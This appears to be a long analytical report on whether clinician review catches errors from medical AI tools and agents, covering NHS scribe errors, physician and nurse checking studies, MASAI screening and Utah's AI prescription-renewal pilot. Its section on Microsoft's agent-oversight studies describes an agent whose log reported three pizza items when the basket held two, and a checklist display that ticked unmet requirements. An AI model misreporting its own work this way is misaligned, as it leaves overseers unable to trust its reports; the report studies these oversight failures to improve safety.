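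The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. The case comes from a warning by Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, which found that patients are often the ones who notice such mistakes. Anyone who compared the scribe's text with the original result could have caught the error before the patient was told.

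More is known about the other case, which Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. A healthy man in his mid-20s in London received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. His record contained a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that helps practices process incoming documents. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, type 2 diabetes and probable angina from heart disease, and listed medicines with doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

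The practice did have a review before action. According to an NHS representative, a member of staff spotted the mistakes and began to correct the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version. The screening invitation presumably followed from the false diagnosis, although nobody has confirmed the link. The day after the man opened the letter, he went for a routine blood test, where a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with him.

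The NHS called this a one-off human error. The reviewer noticed the error but the correction failed, so the case would count as a miss in the arithmetic above. The software could have refused to file a summary with an unfinished correction, and a simple check against a list of real hospitals would have stopped "Health Hospital" before anyone read it. Before the invitation went out, someone could also have compared the new diagnosis with the man's blood tests or the hospital's own letter, but Fortune's account mentions no such check. The patient suffered little more than a worrying evening, but an agent reading the same record could have based its next order on the false angina diagnosis and the list of medicines.

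## Do clinicians catch the errors they are asked to review?

The calculation for the potassium agent was based on the assumption that a reviewer catches 60% of errors, but doctors caught about a third in the experiment that most resembles approving an agent's work.

### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues published that experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies to edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four: one had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach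 bug.

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that 20 doctors reviewing AI drafts missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty ones. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

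Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would misjudge these doctors.

The experiment was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for a reply. But more than one draft in five was faulty, so they had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a good commercial product.

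### Faulty advice on a diagnosis

A doctor who misses an error in an AI's draft might have made the same mistake without AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that tested whether flawed AI advice makes doctors' diagnoses worse. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning, and the doctors given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

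The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. These doctors were also better prepared than most, because they had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could ignore ChatGPT, though about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

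Doctors do not always defer to AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

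That seems to match the 60% assumed for the potassium agent, but it leaves out the cases where the doctor had been wrong too. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of those, the doctor's first answer had also been wrong, and none of the 44 ended up right. The doctors therefore finished with the correct answer in 31 of the 92 cases, again about a third. In only 17 of the 61 failures did a doctor give up a correct answer. In the other 44, the doctor didn't know the answer either, and wouldn't have found it just by trusting the AI less.

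When doctors judged that at least one source cited by the AI supported its wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The study did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and doctors already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more favorably. The true effect of a citation is therefore probably smaller than this gap.

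Two pathology experiments report rates that look more reassuring, but both are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI reading in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the more useful figure is 12 in 120, or one in ten. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. They dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's advice led the expert to correct a mistake.

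Even allowing for this, the lung pathologists did much better than the doctors who reviewed the messages. One likely reason is that pathologists can examine the slide and form their own view without the AI. A clinician who sees only "kidney function acceptable" on the potassium agent's approval screen can't independently judge the patient's kidney function.

### Notes from real visits

The most quoted figures from ordinary care come from the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited and that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Together, these figures suggest that doctors regularly sign notes containing dangerous errors without reading them.

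The 14.9% and 5.3% figures don't establish whether physicians catch errors, because they describe different notes. The 14.9% is 143 of the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, and the 5.3% is 19 of 356 drafts that physicians graded in a survey. The pilot did not check whether those 19 errors remained in the signed notes, so it did not measure how many the physicians caught. An unedited note may also be correct, and the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they graded.

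The variation between doctors is more worrying. One physician changed 1.9% of the AI's words on average and another changed 69.3%. Specialty explains part of this, since ear, nose and throat doctors edited far more than family doctors, and personal preferences about wording presumably explain some of it too. It is still hard to believe that both physicians checked the AI's text equally thoroughly before signing.

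The serious errors could mislead an agent reading the record later. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had not proposed it, and another recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. The 5.3% includes only errors that the physicians noticed when the survey asked them to look.

### Checking an agent's steps

The reviewers in all these studies had a single text or answer to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft in which people checked a chain of actions. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in a trace of text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, who worked for a large technology firm and were not clinicians.

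In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items when the basket contained two.

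The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished task.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

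Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly. The specification drew attention to the result and to choices the agent had made without asking. Each display was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap between the displays.

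For the third study, the researchers built a display that added the checklist and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Two answers in each set were wrong. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 35 correct decisions out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct decisions came from no longer rejecting right answers.

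The new display made people more confident in their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary display. The researchers suspect the green check marks were the cause. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. The potassium agent's approval screen could likewise show a green tick beside "kidney function checked" when the agent had read last year's test.

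Each study had 12 people, so a modest benefit or harm could easily have gone undetected. Participants could also open the browser and redo the task themselves, which a clinician with a full inbox would rarely do.

### Why errors get past reviewers

Time pressure may explain some missed errors, but more time would not solve the whole problem. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people rely on automation too much when they are busy, and hospitals often introduce AI because clinicians are busy. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial had twelve and a half minutes per case. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice no more often than the others, but their errors were larger. If that holds in other fields, a less hurried reviewer of the potassium agent might approve a slightly wrong dose instead of a very wrong one.

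Fluent text makes errors harder to see. A colleague who is guessing tends to hesitate, but a language model can write an invented finding as confidently as a real one. *One note in three* found that two of the three scribes it audited wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still described the rash under "physical examination". The wording does not reveal the error, so the clinician has to remember that the examination never took place.

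Omissions are even harder to catch because they leave nothing on the page to notice. *One note in three* compares four earlier audits of AI-written notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. In its own audit, they made up only 23%. To catch an omission, a reviewer needs an independent idea of what the text should contain. The reply about the sick child gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses, which would have been fine for most children who had one. A doctor had to read the parent's message, think of ketoacidosis and notice that the draft didn't mention it. AHRQ adds that clinicians are less likely to consider a rarer diagnosis once a plausible one is on the screen. But at least 13 of the 20 doctors also missed the typo in the medicine's name, which was visible in the text.

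People also pay less attention when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened even in their experiment, since 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. Clinicians may therefore review a more accurate agent less carefully. Suppose the potassium agent improves until 1,000 runs contain 60 errors instead of 120, but clinicians become less attentive and their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Then 48 errors get through, the same number as before. The 20% is only an illustration, but a vendor's improved accuracy figures are not enough to establish that patients are safer.

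Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need. AHRQ is concerned that clinicians who rely on AI will become less able to do the task alone. It also notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a clinician who signs AI-written notes may know less about the patient when reviewing the next draft. These concerns are plausible but largely unmeasured. But in Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors corrected none of the AI's errors on questions they had first got wrong themselves, so reviewers who lose knowledge would probably catch fewer errors.

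### What the critics object to

Critics of the "clinician in the loop" broadly agree that clinicians miss errors, but disagree about what to do. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object mainly that this moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who they say have neither the time nor the insight into the software to guarantee it.

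The article's example is a thyroid nodule that a doctor judges harmless and an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer. So even a doctor who recognises the error has a reason to go along with it. None of the experiments above imposed comparable consequences for disagreeing, so real catch rates could be lower.

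A legal expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared relying on clinicians to catch AI errors to sending everyone on a football team off the field except the goalkeeper. W. Nicholson Price II, a law scholar at the University of Michigan, likewise argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians. He wants policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

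In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) for the global health network HIFA, Abulibdeh and colleagues call much human oversight symbolic. Like Toro-Tobon, they stress that clinicians work under constraints that prevent real scrutiny, and they add that requiring a clinician to be continuously available is unrealistic in many poorer countries. They go further by arguing that AI can amplify existing inequalities on a large scale, and that a single reviewer cannot detect some of the resulting harms. If the potassium agent booked repeat tests a few days later for patients from one neighbourhood than for everyone else, each date might look acceptable, and even a careful clinician approving one case at a time would not see the pattern. They therefore propose giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians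 to the organisations that design and deploy them. They also want AI to be treated as one voice in a clinical discussion.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen think human review can work under the right conditions. Duke Health's *Comment* on their 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine* lists four things the clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* describes the last as the ability to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of a decision, which is weaker when review comes after the action.

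The four conditions are a good minimum, but the experiments suggest that they aren't enough. The doctors checking messages could rewrite every draft, and those in the Pakistani trial could ignore ChatGPT, so both groups had authority and could intervene. The Pakistani doctors also had a fair amount of time and general training in AI, but they didn't know when this particular system was wrong. In a later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the AI's general accuracy and its reliability on each case raised scores by 7.6 points, which suggests that such knowledge helps.

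The critics' positions are compatible but have different consequences for mandatory review. If van de Sande and colleagues are right, a hospital can require a signature as long as it also provides the four conditions. For Toro-Tobon, a signature is acceptable as one safeguard but must not excuse the developer from making the product safe. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that someone also has to look across cases, even if every reviewer is expert, unhurried and free to say no. They are surely right that case-by-case review can't detect a pattern spread over hundreds of patients.

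### What this means for a required review

A required review stops only the errors that the clinician catches. The table applies the catch rates from three of the experiments to the potassium agent's 120 errors in 1,000 runs. It assumes the most favourable arrangement, in which every action is held as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it.

| Source of the catch rate | Share of errors caught | Errors that still take effect |
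|---|---|---|
| Assumed earlier | 60% | 48 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 54% | 55 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 80 |
| Biro and colleagues | 33% | 80 |

None of these rates comes from clinicians approving an agent's orders, and they don't measure quite the same thing. Participants in the Microsoft study only had to recognise a wrong answer, while the doctors had to correct it. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, the same AI reviewer with the same evidence confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Two hospitals with equally careful doctors could therefore report very different catch rates.

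Even if clinicians catch only a third of the errors, review prevents 40 wrong actions per 1,000 patients, which is a strong argument for it if the alternative is no check at all. But under a rule that requires only a signature, a doctor who catches 5% of errors complies as fully as one who catches 60%. The rule could even do harm if the hospital dropped other safeguards because a doctor signs everything. Suppose an automatic check stops half of the 120 errors before they reach the doctor, and the doctor catches a third of the errors they see. Dropping the check would raise the number of errors that take effect from 40 to 80.

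## What happened when medicine added mandatory stops or removed human checks before?

Medicine had compulsory checks long before AI agents, and researchers have tested a few of them properly. In Philadelphia, researchers blocked doctors from prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together. Hospitals around the world make two nurses check certain medicines before a patient gets them. Laboratories and a Swedish breast screening programme reduced human checking instead, using software to select the results or images that needed less of it. Nobody has shown convincingly that the prescribing block or the nurses' double check made patients healthier, but the Swedish programme found more cancers with far fewer readings.

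### A block on two drugs

A hard stop is software that blocks an action until a condition is met. Hospitals use hard stops because clinicians ignore weaker warnings. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts.

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted by Penn Medicine, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The university's hospital already had pharmacists phone clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway, so a stronger safeguard seemed justified.

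Strom's team tested a block from August 2006 to February 2007. Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all resident doctors, to the block or to the existing phone calls. The block rejected the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exemption for only seven alerts.

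The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the group with the block. In the comparison group, it happened after 20 of the 148 orders (13.5%) that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

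The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the group with the block had a needed drug delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so the problem affected about one in thirteen. The board had at first been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether the trial was ethical.

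The ten-minute measure counted dropping the antibiotic as a success whether or not the patient needed it, so the delayed patients may have contributed to the 57%. The team also did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm.

The block changed prescribing because clinicians couldn't click past it. It probably caused delays because doctors had to call the pharmacist to discuss a patient, whereas pharmacists had previously called them. A busy resident could drop the order, intend to come back to it and forget. Penn's hospitals returned to having pharmacists call, and about 300 patients a year continued to receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

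A held order from the potassium agent carries a similar risk. If nobody signs it on Friday, the patient takes the full dose of spironolactone all weekend. A clinic that counts only the wrong orders it prevented would miss the harm from such delays, which is central to the general case against mandatory review.

### How clinicians react to other hard stops

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed 32 studies, most of which reported that hard stops improved what they targeted. Four studies compared a hard stop directly with a softer alert, and three of them favoured the hard stop. None of the four compared how often each type of alert led to harm.

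TechTarget reports that three of the ten studies of user acceptance found it was poor. In one, a note template required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before continuing. Doctors avoided the template, and recording did not improve. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. Doctors facing a compulsory pain assessment often took the fastest route through it, even if the record contradicted itself. Acceptance was better where hospitals involved users in the design and revised it repeatedly, and one study attributed acceptance to how rarely its stops occurred.

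Stops would be hard to keep rare with an agent. The Philadelphia block's effect faded even though it fired only 194 times in six months among nearly 1,000 clinicians. A clinician responsible for the potassium agent would face a stop with every result. If the software also requires a reason before it releases an order, some clinicians will presumably type whatever gets the order through.

Better prescribing does not always lead to better health, either. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Alerts that compare a drug with a laboratory value, the closest to the potassium example, improved prescribing in nine of eleven studies. But the weaker study designs gave more favourable results, with improvements in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies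 compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Only about one study in six reported on patients' health.

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, so the alerts may reduce harm, but no one has shown that they do.

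### Two nurses checking one medicine

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the double-checking of medicines to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. Redundancy depends on the two checks being independent. If one nurse catches two-thirds of errors, and a second nurse working separately catches two-thirds of the rest, together they catch eight in nine. But in what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse says "this is the 5 mg dose" while handing over the syringe, which makes the second nurse more likely to see 5 mg.

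Johanna Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and included step-by-step instructions for doing one. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these doses, but only 36 (1%) were checked independently. In all the other checks, one nurse told the second nurse at least one detail that the second was supposed to verify.

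The observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. They counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, which helps explain the high rate. The comparison is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because only 231 doses had no complete double-check and they weren't chosen at random. After adjustment, the confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The study therefore doesn't prove that primed checks are useless, but it shows that nurses can comply almost perfectly with a rule while hardly ever doing the check it was meant to require.

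For the remaining 1,577 doses, the second check was optional, and nurses chose to have one about a quarter of the time. The doses they had checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others. This result fits Westbrook's proposal that hospitals let nurses judge when they need a second check. The researchers adjusted for differences such as experience, but nurses who ask for a second check may also be more careful in ways that observers don't record.

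A later trial with 82 nurses tested whether checking independently would solve the problem. The researchers planted errors in simulated medication rounds and had each nurse work both alone and in an independent pair.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

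If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors independently, together they would catch 88.6%. The pairs gained about half of that improvement and took five minutes longer on each set of medicines. Less experienced nurses got no clear benefit, since the fall from 73% to 67% could be chance. One reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when sharing a task. These nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

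Westbrook cites the trial to argue for ending mandatory double-checking, writing that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe the first checker's performance, not the pair's. In her article, she does not mention that pairs caught more errors overall. The stronger parts of her case are the time double-checking takes and her report that nurses considered independent checks unworkable on busy wards. In the Sydney study, each second check took 6.4 minutes of the checking nurse's time, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

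An American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines and followed 4,417 patients over 40 months. Deaths and length of stay did not increase, and Patient Safety Learning's *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024) summarises the result as no effect on reported medication events. However, reported events are a weak measure. A cancer centre in Singapore that made the same change had recorded only six to eight errors a year beforehand, whereas the Sydney observers saw dozens of errors per hundred doses.

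*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checks work better than one. None of the studies had examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British programme, starting in January 2025, to do the research that should have come before the rule. Researchers will observe double-checks in practice, develop a safe way for one nurse to check, and compare the costs and results in a trial.

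The main lesson for AI agents is that seeing a recommendation first primes the reviewer. A clinician who approves the potassium agent's work normally sees "halve the spironolactone" before forming an opinion. A second clinician asked to sign the same screen would be primed in the same way, and both would probably check somewhat less carefully because they were relying on each other.

### Laboratory results that nobody reviews

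The potassium agent may read a result that no laboratory worker has looked at. Many laboratories use autoverification, in which a computer releases results that meet preset rules to the record and holds the rest for a technologist. The rules typically check for analyser faults, incorrect control sample values, results outside set limits and large changes from the patient's last result. Many analysers can also estimate how many blood cells have broken in the sample, so a rule can hold a potassium result that may be falsely high.

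This is escalation only, the arrangement with the fewest human decisions, but the task suits it unusually well. The rules use a small set of measurements, and the software can only release a result or hold it. Before turning the rules on, a laboratory can run them on thousands of old results that technologists have already reviewed and count how many the rules would wrongly have released. It can repeat the test whenever someone changes a rule. The laboratory also regularly tests the analyser with control samples whose values it knows in advance.

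Such validation shows that the rules match technologists' decisions, but not that patients do equally well. It also can't reveal errors that both the rules and the technologists miss. If someone labels a blood sample with the wrong patient's name, a normal potassium result may pass every rule. A technologist looking at the same result would probably release it too, so the laboratory loses little by skipping that review.

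The comparison with a clinician is less favourable to automation. A clinician may remember that a patient stopped taking her tablets last week, even if nobody recorded it. Before removing the clinician's review, a clinic therefore has to find out how often such unrecorded knowledge changes the decision. Testing the agent on old charts would not be enough, because the charts may not contain that knowledge.

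### Fewer readers for most mammograms

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial provides the strongest evidence for removing a human check. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University.

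The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good test of removing a check because a cancer that a second reader would have spotted may appear later as an interval cancer.

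| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites the detection rates from an earlier analysis, along with a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. If workload means the number of readings, about 88% of examinations had one reader and 12% had two.

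The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the arrangement narrowly met that standard. Together with the higher sensitivity, this result is good evidence that most women lost nothing important when the trial removed the second reader.

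The researchers also checked for harm during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers treated it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. Utah also plans to withdraw doctors' review of AI prescribing in stages, though its plan concerns treatment decisions.

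In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every examination, so the trial did not test screening without radiologists. It also introduced the software's marks at the same time as it removed most second readings, so it can't show the effect of removing those readings alone. A comparable design for the potassium agent would keep a clinician deciding every dose change and add a second clinician for the riskiest cases, which is more human review than a single sign-off on twenty finished cases.

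The result also depends on the software's version. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. In a later comparison on past mammograms, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the cancers without a top score would have had only one reader, so the update would have reduced that share from 12.9% to 6.5%. The update seems to be an improvement, but it changes who gets a second reader even if the hospital keeps the same rule. An update to the model behind an agent could change its doses, its messages and the cases it escalates all at once.

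### From one decision to many

Mammography software scores and marks the images, and radiologists decide whether to call the woman back. The potassium agent decides whether to change a dose and by how much, when to repeat the test, what to tell the patient and whether to close the task. Each decision can fail separately and needs its own measure. A clinic could assess dosing by counting hospital admissions for high potassium or worsening heart failure, and task closure by counting abnormal results that nobody followed up. There is no equally obvious measure for accurate messages that patients misunderstand.

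A single clinic would also struggle to gather enough data. MASAI had about 175 interval cancers among nearly 106,000 women, just enough to rule out a 20% increase. A clinic that handled 1,000 abnormal potassium results a year would need about a century to reach the same number of patients. More common harms would need fewer patients, and many clinics could pool their data, but even a convincing result for potassium would be weak evidence of how well the same agent adjusts warfarin.

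Some steps in an agentic workflow are much more like the laboratory's task. If a protocol fixes the date of the repeat test, the software only has to book the right test for the right patient on that date, and a clinic can verify each booking automatically. The clinic could gather enough evidence to stop human review of that step while still reviewing every dose change.

Review points need testing too. The Philadelphia trial is a useful model because its researchers looked for patients who went without treatment as well as for changes in prescribing. A clinic adding a stop to the potassium agent could record how long each order waits and whether the clinician opened the test result before signing. It could also ask some clinicians to choose a dose before seeing the agent's, to test whether they catch more errors that way.

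## What has Utah learned by planning to withdraw physician review in stages?

Utah is doing roughly what a careful clinic would do before it stopped reviewing the potassium agent. In the state's pilots, physicians check every prescription renewal that an AI system recommends, and the state plans to reduce the checking in stages if the results are good. In October 2026, the oldest pilot was still reported to be in its first stage, and the state does not appear to have announced a move to the second stage since. Utah has therefore learned something about how often physicians agree with the AI, but very little about what happens once they stop checking.

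Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a profession's regulator not to enforce certain state rules against one company for a limited time. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the main purpose of these agreements as gathering evidence on whether a rule needs to change. The first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, a telehealth company with an AI health assistant. Despite its title, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final text that the parties signed in October 2025.

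The agreement covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of 192 drugs, including spironolactone. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, so it could not halve the spironolactone in the potassium example, but it could renew the full dose for a patient whose potassium was 5.8. Utah can waive only state rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, though the federal position remains disputed, including in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

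### One renewal, step by step

A patient who wants more spironolactone goes through six steps under the agreement.

1. **Identity check.** The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. **Photograph of the label.** The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient. If it can't, the patient gets an email address for technical support and the renewal goes no further.
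3. **Pharmacy-record query.** The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
4. **Questions to the patient.** The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent illness. It also asks whether the patient has had the laboratory tests the drug requires.
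5. **Decision.** The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case. Conflicting information, a complex case or a possible complication of the drug should trigger escalation, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.
6. **Transmission.** The renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

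The photograph and the pharmacy record are evidence of what someone prescribed, but the AI depends on the patient's answers for nearly everything about her current health. A patient can truthfully say that she had a blood test last month without knowing that her potassium was high. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), its chair, Alan Smith, warned in May that patients may leave out medical history, intentionally or not.

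### The three phases

In the first phase, which the signed agreement applies to the first 250 patients, a physician must review each renewal between steps 5 and 6. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. In the third phase, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Escalation continues in all three phases.

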